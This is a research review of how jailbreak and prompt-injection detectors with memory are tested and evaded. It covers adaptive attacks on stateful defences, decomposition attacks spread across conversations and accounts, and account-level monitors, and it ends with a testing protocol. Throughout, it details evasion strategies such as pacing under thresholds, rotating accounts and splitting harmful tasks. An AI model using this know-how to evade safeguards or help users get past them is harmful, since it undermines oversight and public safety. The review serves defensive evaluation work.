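The detector needs 50 earlier pictures before it can calculate D, so it can't flag about the first 50 attempts from each new account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that the detector flagged fewer than 2% of the pictures in an attack, which is about the rate of one alarm in every 51 pictures. Attackers who carried on after each alarm succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time.

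Li, Shan and colleagues proposed Blacklight, a detector that keeps one memory for all users, so opening a new account doesn't help an attacker. It reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 short codes and rejects the picture if enough codes, 25 by default, match those of any stored picture. The team tested it against five kinds of attack on four image collections. Blacklight detected all of them, within seven pictures on average for every attack but one, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 pictures.

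Blacklight's operator wipes its memory every day or two to save storage. Li, Shan and colleagues tested an attacker who knows all the settings, stops at each rejection and resumes after the next wipe. This is the closest published test of pacing against a detector's memory. Waiting worked, but the attacker could make only about one attempt a day. The fastest attack took an average of 1,125 pictures spread over 1,092 wipes, or about three years with daily wipes. The slowest took 65,837 wipes, or about 180 years.

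### Attackers who learned from rejections

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues got far better results with an attacker who knew less. Their attacker doesn't know which detector is running, or whether there is one. It uses early rejections to estimate how different the pictures have to be to pass, then keeps them just that different. Feng and colleagues added this strategy to six existing attacks.

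The next table covers the three detectors that respond by rejecting a query. PIHA is an image detector similar to Blacklight, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier. Each range runs from the least to the most successful of the six attacks.

| Detector | Test data | Success of standard attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 0% | 81–99% |
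| Blacklight | ImageNet (larger pictures) | 0% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight | CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0% | 73–100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| PIHA | CelebA-HQ | 0–39% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malicious software | 0–91% | 30–100% |

At least one adapted attack reached a 99% success rate in every row. The difference from standard attacks is clearest for Blacklight, which had stopped all of them. IIoT-SDA was already weak, since one standard attack succeeded against it 91% of the time.

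HopSkipJump, an attack used in both studies, shows how much strategy matters. When the attacker knew Blacklight's settings and waited for wipes, it needed 1,092 of them. On the same image collection, the version that learned from rejections succeeded 82% of the time without waiting, using an average of 1,615 pictures. Blacklight's designers had tested attackers who knew all the settings, but not one who used rejections to tune the attack. A test against an informed attacker can therefore miss a weakness that a less informed attacker finds with a better method.

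Feng and colleagues then tried to repair Blacklight. Making it also reject pictures that were less alike raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they ran Blacklight and PIHA together, attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time. They also considered returning random labels instead of rejections, which would hide from attackers that they had been detected. But an attacker could then get the wrong label they wanted by submitting the same unaltered picture twice.

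The attacks were also cheap. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of an attack on small pictures, and the largest increase was about $18. Feng's team didn't need to adapt the attacks to beat the older detector from Chen and colleagues. The team checked whether the system banned accounts, then spread standard attacks over several accounts, and succeeded at least 98% of the time. The fastest attack needed only two accounts.

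### What carries over to conversations

As with Blacklight, an attacker can infer a conversation-aware detector's settings from its alarms, although the model's own refusals make the alarms harder to interpret. Keeping the settings secret didn't protect Blacklight, and it may not protect a jailbreak detector for long either.

The three-year figure is much less reassuring for conversations. Waiting was slow because the attack needed about a thousand pictures, but a jailbreak may need only a few risky turns. If a detector wiped its memory daily and let one such turn through between wipes, an attacker who needed five would finish in five days. However, an attacker who needs only a few turns also has fewer chances to learn from alarms, and the alarms may draw attention to the account.

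The detectors also store different things. Blacklight compares each new picture with stored ones and checks whether any single match is close enough. It doesn't add up weak evidence from several pictures, and a stored picture counts in full until the operator deletes it. Its results are therefore relevant to how long a detector's memory lasts and what happens when it is cleared, but not to gradual decay or the weighting of turns.

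Changing text without losing its meaning is harder than changing a few pixels. In a preliminary experiment, Feng and colleagues adapted their strategy to a film-review classifier protected by Blacklight. Blacklight cut the success rate of a standard word-substitution attack from 100% to 0%. The adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time, but it changed 20% of the words on average. A review may still be readable after that much rewriting, but a multi-turn jailbreak also has to get a useful answer from the model.

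### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) is the broadest test of language-model defences. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve.

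Of the twelve defences, two are against jailbreaks and ten are against prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a calendar entry. If the model follows them, it may send private data to the attacker or delete a file.

All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose some text, score how well it works, keep the best candidates and use them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

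- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal calculations to estimate which change of wording would help most. They need access to those internals, and the team considers them unreliable for text.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. The attacking model received the methodology section of the paper describing each defence.
- **Evolutionary search** has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with feedback from the target system and a score from another model. It could make up to 800 attempts per task.
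- **Human red-teaming**, in which people try to break the system themselves, took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the success rate of the automated attacks. For defences that work with any model, the figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the table lists another model.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success |
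|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction to the prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
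| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate classifier | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
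| MELON | Runs the model again on a dummy task and compares its actions | Search | 95% with Llama 3.3 70B |

The MELON test is one of the few that measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time, as shown in the table, with full knowledge of MELON's paper and software. Knowing the defence helped, but most of the success came from persistent search.

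Success also depended on the model behind the defence. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, with success rates between 47% and 81% depending on the defence, and 75% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would raise these rates, but they didn't test that.

### What the classifiers contributed

The four separate classifiers are the most similar of the twelve defences to a jailbreak detector, because they score text and block it if the score is above a threshold. The next table compares them using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a fixed template from AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for AI agents. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

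| Classifier | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard stopped every template attack but only 29% of the adaptive attacks. With PIGuard, the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no classifier. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stop as many attacks at a threshold with an acceptable number of false alarms. The classifiers did slow the search, multiplying the median number of attempts by between 1.6 and 3.5.

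The usual contrast between "near zero" success for static attacks and "above 90%" for adaptive ones is also too simple. Three of the four classifiers let through a substantial share of even the fixed-template attacks. Against GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded, with or without a defence, so a static test on that model would make any defence look perfect.

The search received each classifier's decision and also its confidence score, which chatbot users normally don't get. The people in the competition didn't get these scores or know whether a defence was running, but at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the competition shared with the search. The search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

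### No conversation memory among the twelve

As Nasr and colleagues describe them, none of the twelve defences carries evidence from one turn of a conversation to the next. MELON keeps a list of the model's actions, but only to compare two runs of the same task. Model Armor is proprietary, so it could have features that the paper doesn't mention. The two defences against jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, change the prompt or the model and are not detectors.

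The results still matter for memory-based detectors that score each turn with this kind of classifier. If an attacker can find wording that the classifier scores as harmless, the memory has nothing to add up, as happened to Corll's detector with gradual attacks.

However, memory might help against the search that produces such wording, because the search involves many failures. Between 0.0% and 2.4% of the submissions in the competition got past MELON, depending on the model. At 2.4%, an attacker makes about 40 failed attempts for each success. The competition did not penalise failures, but a detector that counted them might stop the attacker before an attempt succeeded. Lakera, a company that sells protection for language models, recommends using session history to block suspicious users before they can make unlimited attempts. The recommendation is plausible, but Feng's results with multiple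 accounts suggest that attackers could get around such blocking by spreading their attempts across accounts.

### More prompt-injection tests

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to eight defences and succeeded more than half the time against every one. One of the defences asks a language model whether a text contains an injection, and another puts markers around outside text to separate it from the user's instructions.

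Zhan and colleagues report that adapted attacks on defended agents succeeded more often than ordinary attacks on undefended ones. Because the adapted attacks were also stronger, this doesn't mean that the defences made the agents weaker.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested AI agents that started each round afresh against attackers that could read the agent's earlier replies and change their approach. In each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios, a language model tried to make an agent reveal something, take a wrong decision or carry out a prohibited action. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases when only the first round counted, and in 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds.

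Part of that increase may come from repetition alone. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing from the replies would still have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Separating the effect of repetition from that of learning would require a comparison with an attacker who makes 15 attempts without reading the replies. Either way, the result shows that a one-round test can badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who gets 15 rounds.

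Combining three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as using the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate of the agents, but in one scenario attackers succeeded against it 60% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the two other agents.

These figures are weak evidence about whether a detector with memory would have stopped the attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports that, in follow-up tests, the choice of what history and state to keep made an important difference. The software lets testers change the session state, so researchers could use the same benchmark to compare detectors with different memories.

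### Red-teaming a classifier that reads the conversation

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on human attacks against a detector that reads a conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of an earlier design, run through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants, who looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours).

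That design used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Later testing found attacks that exploited this separation with replies that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't read the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation.

They compared four systems using eight questions. A high-risk breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The universal jailbreaks in the next table are attacks that got that much detail on all eight.

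| System | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 in the reward programme |
| Production-grade system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

Participants needed 27 hours on average to find the four universal jailbreaks against the older system, and 100 hours to find the one against the exchange classifier. The production-grade system had about 1,736 hours of testing, and its only high-risk breach took 30 hours to find.

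The newer systems had lower breach rates, but there were too few breaches to establish the size of the improvement. At the older system's rate, the exchange classifier would have had about four breaches in 226,000 attempts, and it had two. For the production-grade system, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.01 to 2.8 breaches per 100,000 attempts, which includes the older system's rate. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because attempts by the same participant aren't independent. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and questions for the two-stage test.

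Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that exists. The paper doesn't report a similar success against the production-grade system, which might be stronger or might have faced less capable attackers.

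Anthropic also thanks the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system. The main text doesn't give results from these tests or identify the experts mentioned in the footnote.

### How far these tests reach into memory

The exchange classifier is conversation-aware, so this is the closest test on language models. But the results don't separate attacks spread over many turns from those contained in one message. Participants could use either, and those who found an attack that worked in one message had little reason to pace it over several. They also knew less than the attacker in the earlier calculations, who knows every setting. Cunningham and colleagues followed the 2025 protocol, so participants probably knew the general design, but the paper doesn't describe giving them thresholds or weights.

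The production-grade system has a memory that decays. Its first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model writes. The probe scores each token, and the system takes an exponentially weighted average of the scores so that one misleading token doesn't cause an alarm. During the trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The final score for those exchanges gave the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45.

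This average covers only a short stretch of text. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with a window of 16 tokens, or about a dozen English words, then switched to the weighted average when using it. The red-teaming therefore tested a system with decay, but not decay over the turns of a conversation, and no result shows whether anyone tried to exploit the decay.

The paper's separate tests of the probe used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and the best version let through about 1.4% of attacks. The attacks in those exchanges could not adapt to the probe, so the 1.4% is a static result.

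The following table sorts the tests by how directly they bear on memory in a jailbreak detector.

| Test | What the attackers knew | Bearing on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for Blacklight's memory to empty | All settings except the random values in the fingerprints | Direct test of pacing, but with pictures |
| Feng and colleagues on four detectors | Only how the system responded | Direct test of memory, but mostly with pictures |
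| Cunningham and colleagues on exchange classifiers | Probably the general design | Similar component that reads the conversation; no separate result for multi-turn attacks |
| Nasr and colleagues on four separate classifiers | Scores and decisions for the search; nothing about the defence for the people | Similar component without memory |
| Nasr and colleagues on the other eight defences | From nothing to the full published method | Analogy only |
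| Zhan and colleagues on eight defences | The defence in use | Analogy only |
| Jain and colleagues on agents | The agent's earlier replies | Analogy only; the attacker had a memory and the agent did not |

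## What if the attack is spread over several conversations or accounts?

A detector that keeps a separate memory for each conversation usually starts from zero in a new chat, but the user still has every answer from the earlier chats. An attacker close to the threshold can therefore open a new conversation instead of waiting for old evidence to decay.

In their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues classify monitors by how much they observe. A turn-level monitor sees the current message or exchange, a session-level monitor sees one whole conversation, and a cross-session monitor can link several conversations and examine them together. If an attacker puts each part of a task in its own conversation and combines the answers elsewhere, only a cross-session monitor has all the parts. Li and colleagues infer this from how the attacks are built. Their experiments cover only attacks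 within a single dialogue.

### What a reset does to the undetected budget

Suppose an attacker divides 20 turns evenly among n conversations. A leaky sum with threshold h and decay factor a starts from zero in each conversation, so it lets through a total just under h × [n + (1 − a)(20 − n)]. The table applies the same reasoning to the other simple detectors, again with h = 1.

| Detector | One conversation of 20 turns | Four conversations of 5 turns | Twenty conversations of 1 turn |
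|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Leaky sum, a = 0.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 20 |
| Leaky sum, a = 0.95 | 1.95 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Window, w = 6 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.15 | 4 | 7 | 23 |

Splitting an attack across conversations weakens the plain sum the most. Within one conversation, it was the only detector that a patient attacker couldn't outlast, but each new conversation raises the total score it allows by 1, so an attack with a total score of 3 can pass in four conversations. If each conversation contains only one message, none of the detectors has any history to use, and only a filter on single messages still limits the attacker. If that filter blocks scores of 0.7 or more, the total over twenty turns stays below 14.

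An attacker may not need many conversations. The harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues used have a median of seven parts.

Keeping a single plain sum for the whole account would bring the budget back to 1, but ordinary use would eventually trigger the alarm, as it does in a long conversation. A monitor that follows an account for months therefore has to forget over time or keep only selected information.

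### Does splitting a task across conversations work?

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into harmless-looking subtasks and combines the answers outside the model. The attacker has to repeat any context that a new conversation needs and make the pieces fit together at the end. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested whether this extra work helps the attacker. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the parts of two harmful tasks: making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device. The models received the parts in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate conversations with no shared history. Each combination of model, task and delivery method was run 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all.

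An attack counted as successful if the combined result met at least half the items on a rubric. The success rate was 18.7% with one message, 26% with several turns and 37.4% with separate conversations. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were in separate conversations. Splitting the task made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Because of a flaw in the rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol got the point for a login page without a "demo" label in 21.7% of its phishing runs, although it never produced a login page. Such points make the halfway mark easier to reach, so the increase between delivery methods is more reliable than the success rates.

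### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

An attack can succeed without giving the attacker anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure the difference. Their attacker has two models: a weak one without restrictions, running locally, and a strong one whose safeguards refuse harmful requests. The weak model splits the task, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers. Misuse uplift is the gain over using the weak model alone:

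Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share that the attacker completes correctly with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly.

Measuring uplift takes questions that the weak model gets wrong and the strong model refuses, but that a capable model could answer if it were willing. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. They then filtered the 4,800 results in three steps:

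1. They kept the 4,042 questions on which three capable models that rarely refuse gave the same answer. Agreement stood in for correctness.
2. They kept the 1,227 of these that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused.
3. They kept questions that the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions.

The appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, which doesn't match the 4,800. By either count, about 1% or fewer survived. The team also made 15 cybersecurity questions, and uplift was smaller on those.

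Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. "Best jailbreak" is the highest result among four methods, including Crescendo.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
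| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Newer models have superseded all four, so these rates don't describe current systems. Decomposition had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly. Ordinary jailbreaks did better against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. For the improved version, the team trained the weak model on 700 examples of splitting up harmless questions. Splitting lowered accuracy on questions that the strong model doesn't refuse, so the attack's advantage comes from avoiding refusals, not from better reasoning.

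The 49-point gap between asking directly and improved decomposition overstates how much GPT-5 added. When Qwen2.5-7B handled every step without a strong model, it got between 27.6% and 33.2% of questions right, depending on the number of parts. GPT-5 added about 17 to 23 percentage points to that. Random guessing gets 25% right with four options per question, as in the paper's examples. Crescendo's 13.0% is lower because refusals count as wrong answers.

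Uplift also depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. GPT-5's help raised accuracy from 34% to 71% when that model was Llama 3.1 405B, but accuracy stayed at 73% when it was Qwen3-235B. As unrestricted models improve, the same attack on the same strong model may give the attacker no uplift.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the fragments. If it refused most of the others, the attacker received roughly one refusal for every answer, and an account-level monitor could count those refusals.

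### Scoring the user instead of the message

Brown and colleagues first tested a filter on single messages. They labelled messages derived from their 50 refused questions as harmful and those derived from ordinary WMDP questions as harmless. The eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but 0.60 on fragments from decomposition attacks. Training on a fifth of the messages raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

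They then tested account-level monitors, which link separate conversations of the same user. A monitor that reads only the latest messages (30 in their setup) has the same weakness as any other window. Their alternative keeps the 30 messages with the highest individual scores, however old they are. A language model reads these messages together and classifies the user as harmful or not. If the user is classified as harmful, the operator denies all their further requests.

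In tests on histories of 10 to 400 messages, the buffer raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B. The next table shows the share of alarms that were correct when harmless messages diluted the attack.

| Harmful share of attacker's messages | Message filter, 90% recall | Buffer, 90% recall | Message filter, 99% recall | Buffer, 99% recall |
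|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% | 10.0% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

At least four out of five of the buffer's alarms were false. The paper's "false-positive rate" is the share of alarms that were false, since in every case it equals 100% minus the share of correct alarms. Calculating the share of harmless users flagged requires the proportion of attackers among the test users, which the paper doesn't give. If one in ten users was an attacker, the buffer flagged about 43% of harmless users in the first row at 90% recall.

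The comparison misleadingly makes the buffer seem almost immune to dilution. The message filter's figures appear to count messages. At 99% recall they nearly match the share of harmful messages, which is what a filter would get by flagging everything. The buffer's figures count users, and the proportion of attackers among users doesn't change when each attacker sends more harmless messages.

The last rows have another problem. If no history was longer than 400 messages, at most about one in ten "attackers" in the 1-in-4,000 row had sent a harmful message. A recall of 90% or more would then mean the buffer flagged nearly everyone. The AUROC results are better evidence that the buffer helps, though Brown and colleagues conclude that dilution still causes many more false alarms with every classifier they tried.

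They define success as flagging the attacker before the task is complete, but do not report the detection delay. An attack that needs at most twelve calls per question could finish before a buffer of 30 messages is half full.

### What to remember from earlier conversations

The buffer selects messages by how suspicious they look when they arrive. Isak and Dressman object that a harmless-looking login form may become evidence only when the same user later obtains the other parts of a phishing kit. Their detector, Magnet, therefore records what the model has produced. Experts list the components needed for each type of attack, and a language model reads the replies in each conversation and marks which components they contain. The account's record is

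V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

where vⱼ is a list of ones and zeros for conversation j, one entry per component. Magnet flags the account when V contains a set share of the components of any attack. Each component counts once and never expires, so harmless or repeated conversations don't dilute the record. The drawback is that Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components.

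Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives, a detector that judges each conversation alone and a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages. Their published rates are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases.

| Detector | Attacks found | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
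| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Linking conversations made a large difference, but Magnet found only five more attacks than the buffer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, Isak and Dressman flooded the history with up to 25 copies of one attack conversation. The buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Nobody tried to evade Magnet itself, and every attacker used a single account.

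*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) did include an attacker that adapts, though not to the linked memory. The benchmark has 26 attacks on companies' AI agents, most of them spread over 20 to 40 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the sessions one at a time, all together in a full log, or through a buffer of 50 selected messages. Another model then used the one-at-a-time judge's criticisms to rewrite each session that judge had flagged, for up to six rounds.

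| What the judge reads | Attacks found before rewriting | After rewriting | Ordinary harmless cases flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full log fitted into the model's input, yet the judge missed half the rewritten attacks. In six of the missed attacks, it had caught at least one session when it read the sessions separately, but the many innocent-looking sessions in the log obscured the evidence. A detector with linked memory can therefore miss attacks that a conversation-level detector would catch. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result by Hills and colleagues (2026), in which an AI agent spread a covert task over several code submissions. Monitors with more history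 still missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

The buffer held up best, but an attacker who knew how it selected messages would probably target that selection process. The study is also small and uses one family of judging models, and Azarafrooz works at a security company, Intrinsec AI. The first flag came somewhat earlier with the buffer (at a depth of 0.30 in the scenario, compared with 0.35 for the full log), but the judge read messages that had already been collected, so these figures don't measure delay in live use.

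### Changing accounts

An account-level memory limits only an attacker who stays on one account. If the monitor keeps a plain sum for each account with a threshold of 1, an attacker with four accounts can get a total of 3 past it, just as four conversations could before. Feng and colleagues' fastest attack on an image detector needed only two accounts. A twelve-call decomposition attack could use a different account for each call, leaving the monitor with one message per account.

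Brown and colleagues discuss account rotation but didn't test it. They argue that new accounts take time and money to set up, especially if each needs its own payment method or identity check, and that opening and switching between them may itself look unusual. Providers could also adopt identity checks like those banks perform under "know your customer" rules. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment instrument, device, login token or internet address, but don't establish which of these would still work against an attacker who adapts.

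Some of these links are more reliable than others. An attacker can easily change their internet address, and thousands of people at a university may share one, so linking accounts by address can miss attackers and group strangers together. A payment card is harder to replace, but free accounts don't need one.

Linking accounts at one company doesn't help if the attacker uses several companies. Isak and Dressman expect that sending each subtask to the model least likely to recognise it would make the attack stronger, but they didn't test this. Companies can't monitor the final step in any case, because the attacker combines the answers on their own computer.

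Account bans can still disrupt real campaigns. Brown and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers broke intrusions into requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic responded in part by banning the accounts. Its report doesn't specify how the attackers divided the work among the accounts, so the case is evidence that investigators can find such accounts, but not that an automatic monitor would have linked them in time.

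### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

Both companies say they act on whole accounts, but their statements contain no recall or false-positive rates for linked conversations. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards handle "cross conversation context" for its Astra model. It also describes offline detection, which can examine activity after the fact, and separate treatment for accounts it considers higher risk.

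The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, which summarises an OpenAI post, lists banning a user's other accounts and taking steps to stop new ones. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* covers an OpenAI threat report that describes misuse by groups of accounts. OpenAI's investigators therefore link accounts in some cases, but neither article explains how.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company uses its own detection systems and user reports to act against accounts that break its rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, and an earlier edition lists 1.45 million for the previous six months. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so the nearly eightfold increase doesn't show how many decomposition attacks the company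 caught.

### What linking conversations costs harmless users

An account-level monitor has to keep a record between conversations, whereas a detector that works within one conversation can delete its memory when that conversation ends. The buffer that Brown and colleagues propose keeps the 30 messages that look most dangerous when read on their own. For a harmless user, these may be questions about an overdose, an abusive partner or a criminal charge. An employee, a hacker or a court that gained access to the record would find the user's most sensitive messages already picked out. Magnet's list of ones and zeros reveals less, but if the operator deletes the conversations behind it, a user who appeals can't show that an entry is wrong. Linking accounts by device or payment card means collecting more personal data.

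Shared accounts cause a different problem, because the monitor treats several people as one. In a small company, one employee might build a login page while another writes password-reset emails and a third sets up a server. Together, their requests could match much of a phishing checklist. The problem is worse when a business offers its own app through a single account with the model's provider, because all the app's users send messages through that account and a ban would cut off everyone.

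A single specialist can tick every item on a checklist through harmless work. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of ticking each of four components, independently. After 20 conversations, about 0.1% of harmless users would have ticked all four, but after 200 conversations 56% would have. Magnet's permanent record stops attackers from waiting for earlier conversations to be forgotten, but it also counts against people who use a model every day for years. Isak and Dressman's harmless examples came from public chats and failed attack attempts, so they don't measure this effect. Even at the rate of 6 false alarms in 168 cases, about 36,000 of every million harmless accounts would be flagged.

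In Azarafrooz's tests, the buffer flagged none of the ordinary harmless cases but 3 of the 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate for these look-alikes could be anywhere from about 5% to 51%.

A real attacker's questions may be hard to distinguish from ordinary curiosity. Brown and colleagues cite the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to news reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Sport shooters ask the same things, so a monitor sensitive enough to stop him on those questions alone would also stop many of them.

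It is hard to tell from outside how often companies ban accounts by mistake. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 successful appeals. The successful appeals amount to 3% of appeals and 0.14% of bans, but neither figure is an error rate because most banned users never appealed.

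## How should a detector be tested against an informed attacker?

A test should measure how often an attacker who knows how the detector works can complete a harmful task before any alarm. An attack fails if it stays below the detector's threshold but gets no useful help. The detector fails if it raises an alarm only after the model has given the last answer the attacker needed.

A detector may raise its alarm on the same turn that the attacker gets the last answer, so testers need a rule for who wins. The defender should win only if the detector can stop that answer from getting through. Anthropic's exchange classifier can, because it can cut off a reply in progress, but THRD checks replies too late to stop them.

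Testers also have to define what counts as a successful attack. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ask researchers running multi-turn studies to state whether success requires one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. The completed task is the better criterion for a detector with memory, because a decomposition attack may never produce a reply that looks harmful by itself. A judge can score such attacks by listing the parts each task needs and checking them off wherever they appear.

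### The test, step by step

Testers should finish the first four steps before the first attack, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

1. Freeze the detector, including its turn scorer, decay, window, weights, threshold and response to an alarm. Freeze the model behind it too, with its standing instructions, sampling settings and tools.
2. Set the threshold on real harmless conversations, ideally from the service that will use the detector. Measure the false-positive rate on other conversations that played no part in setting it.
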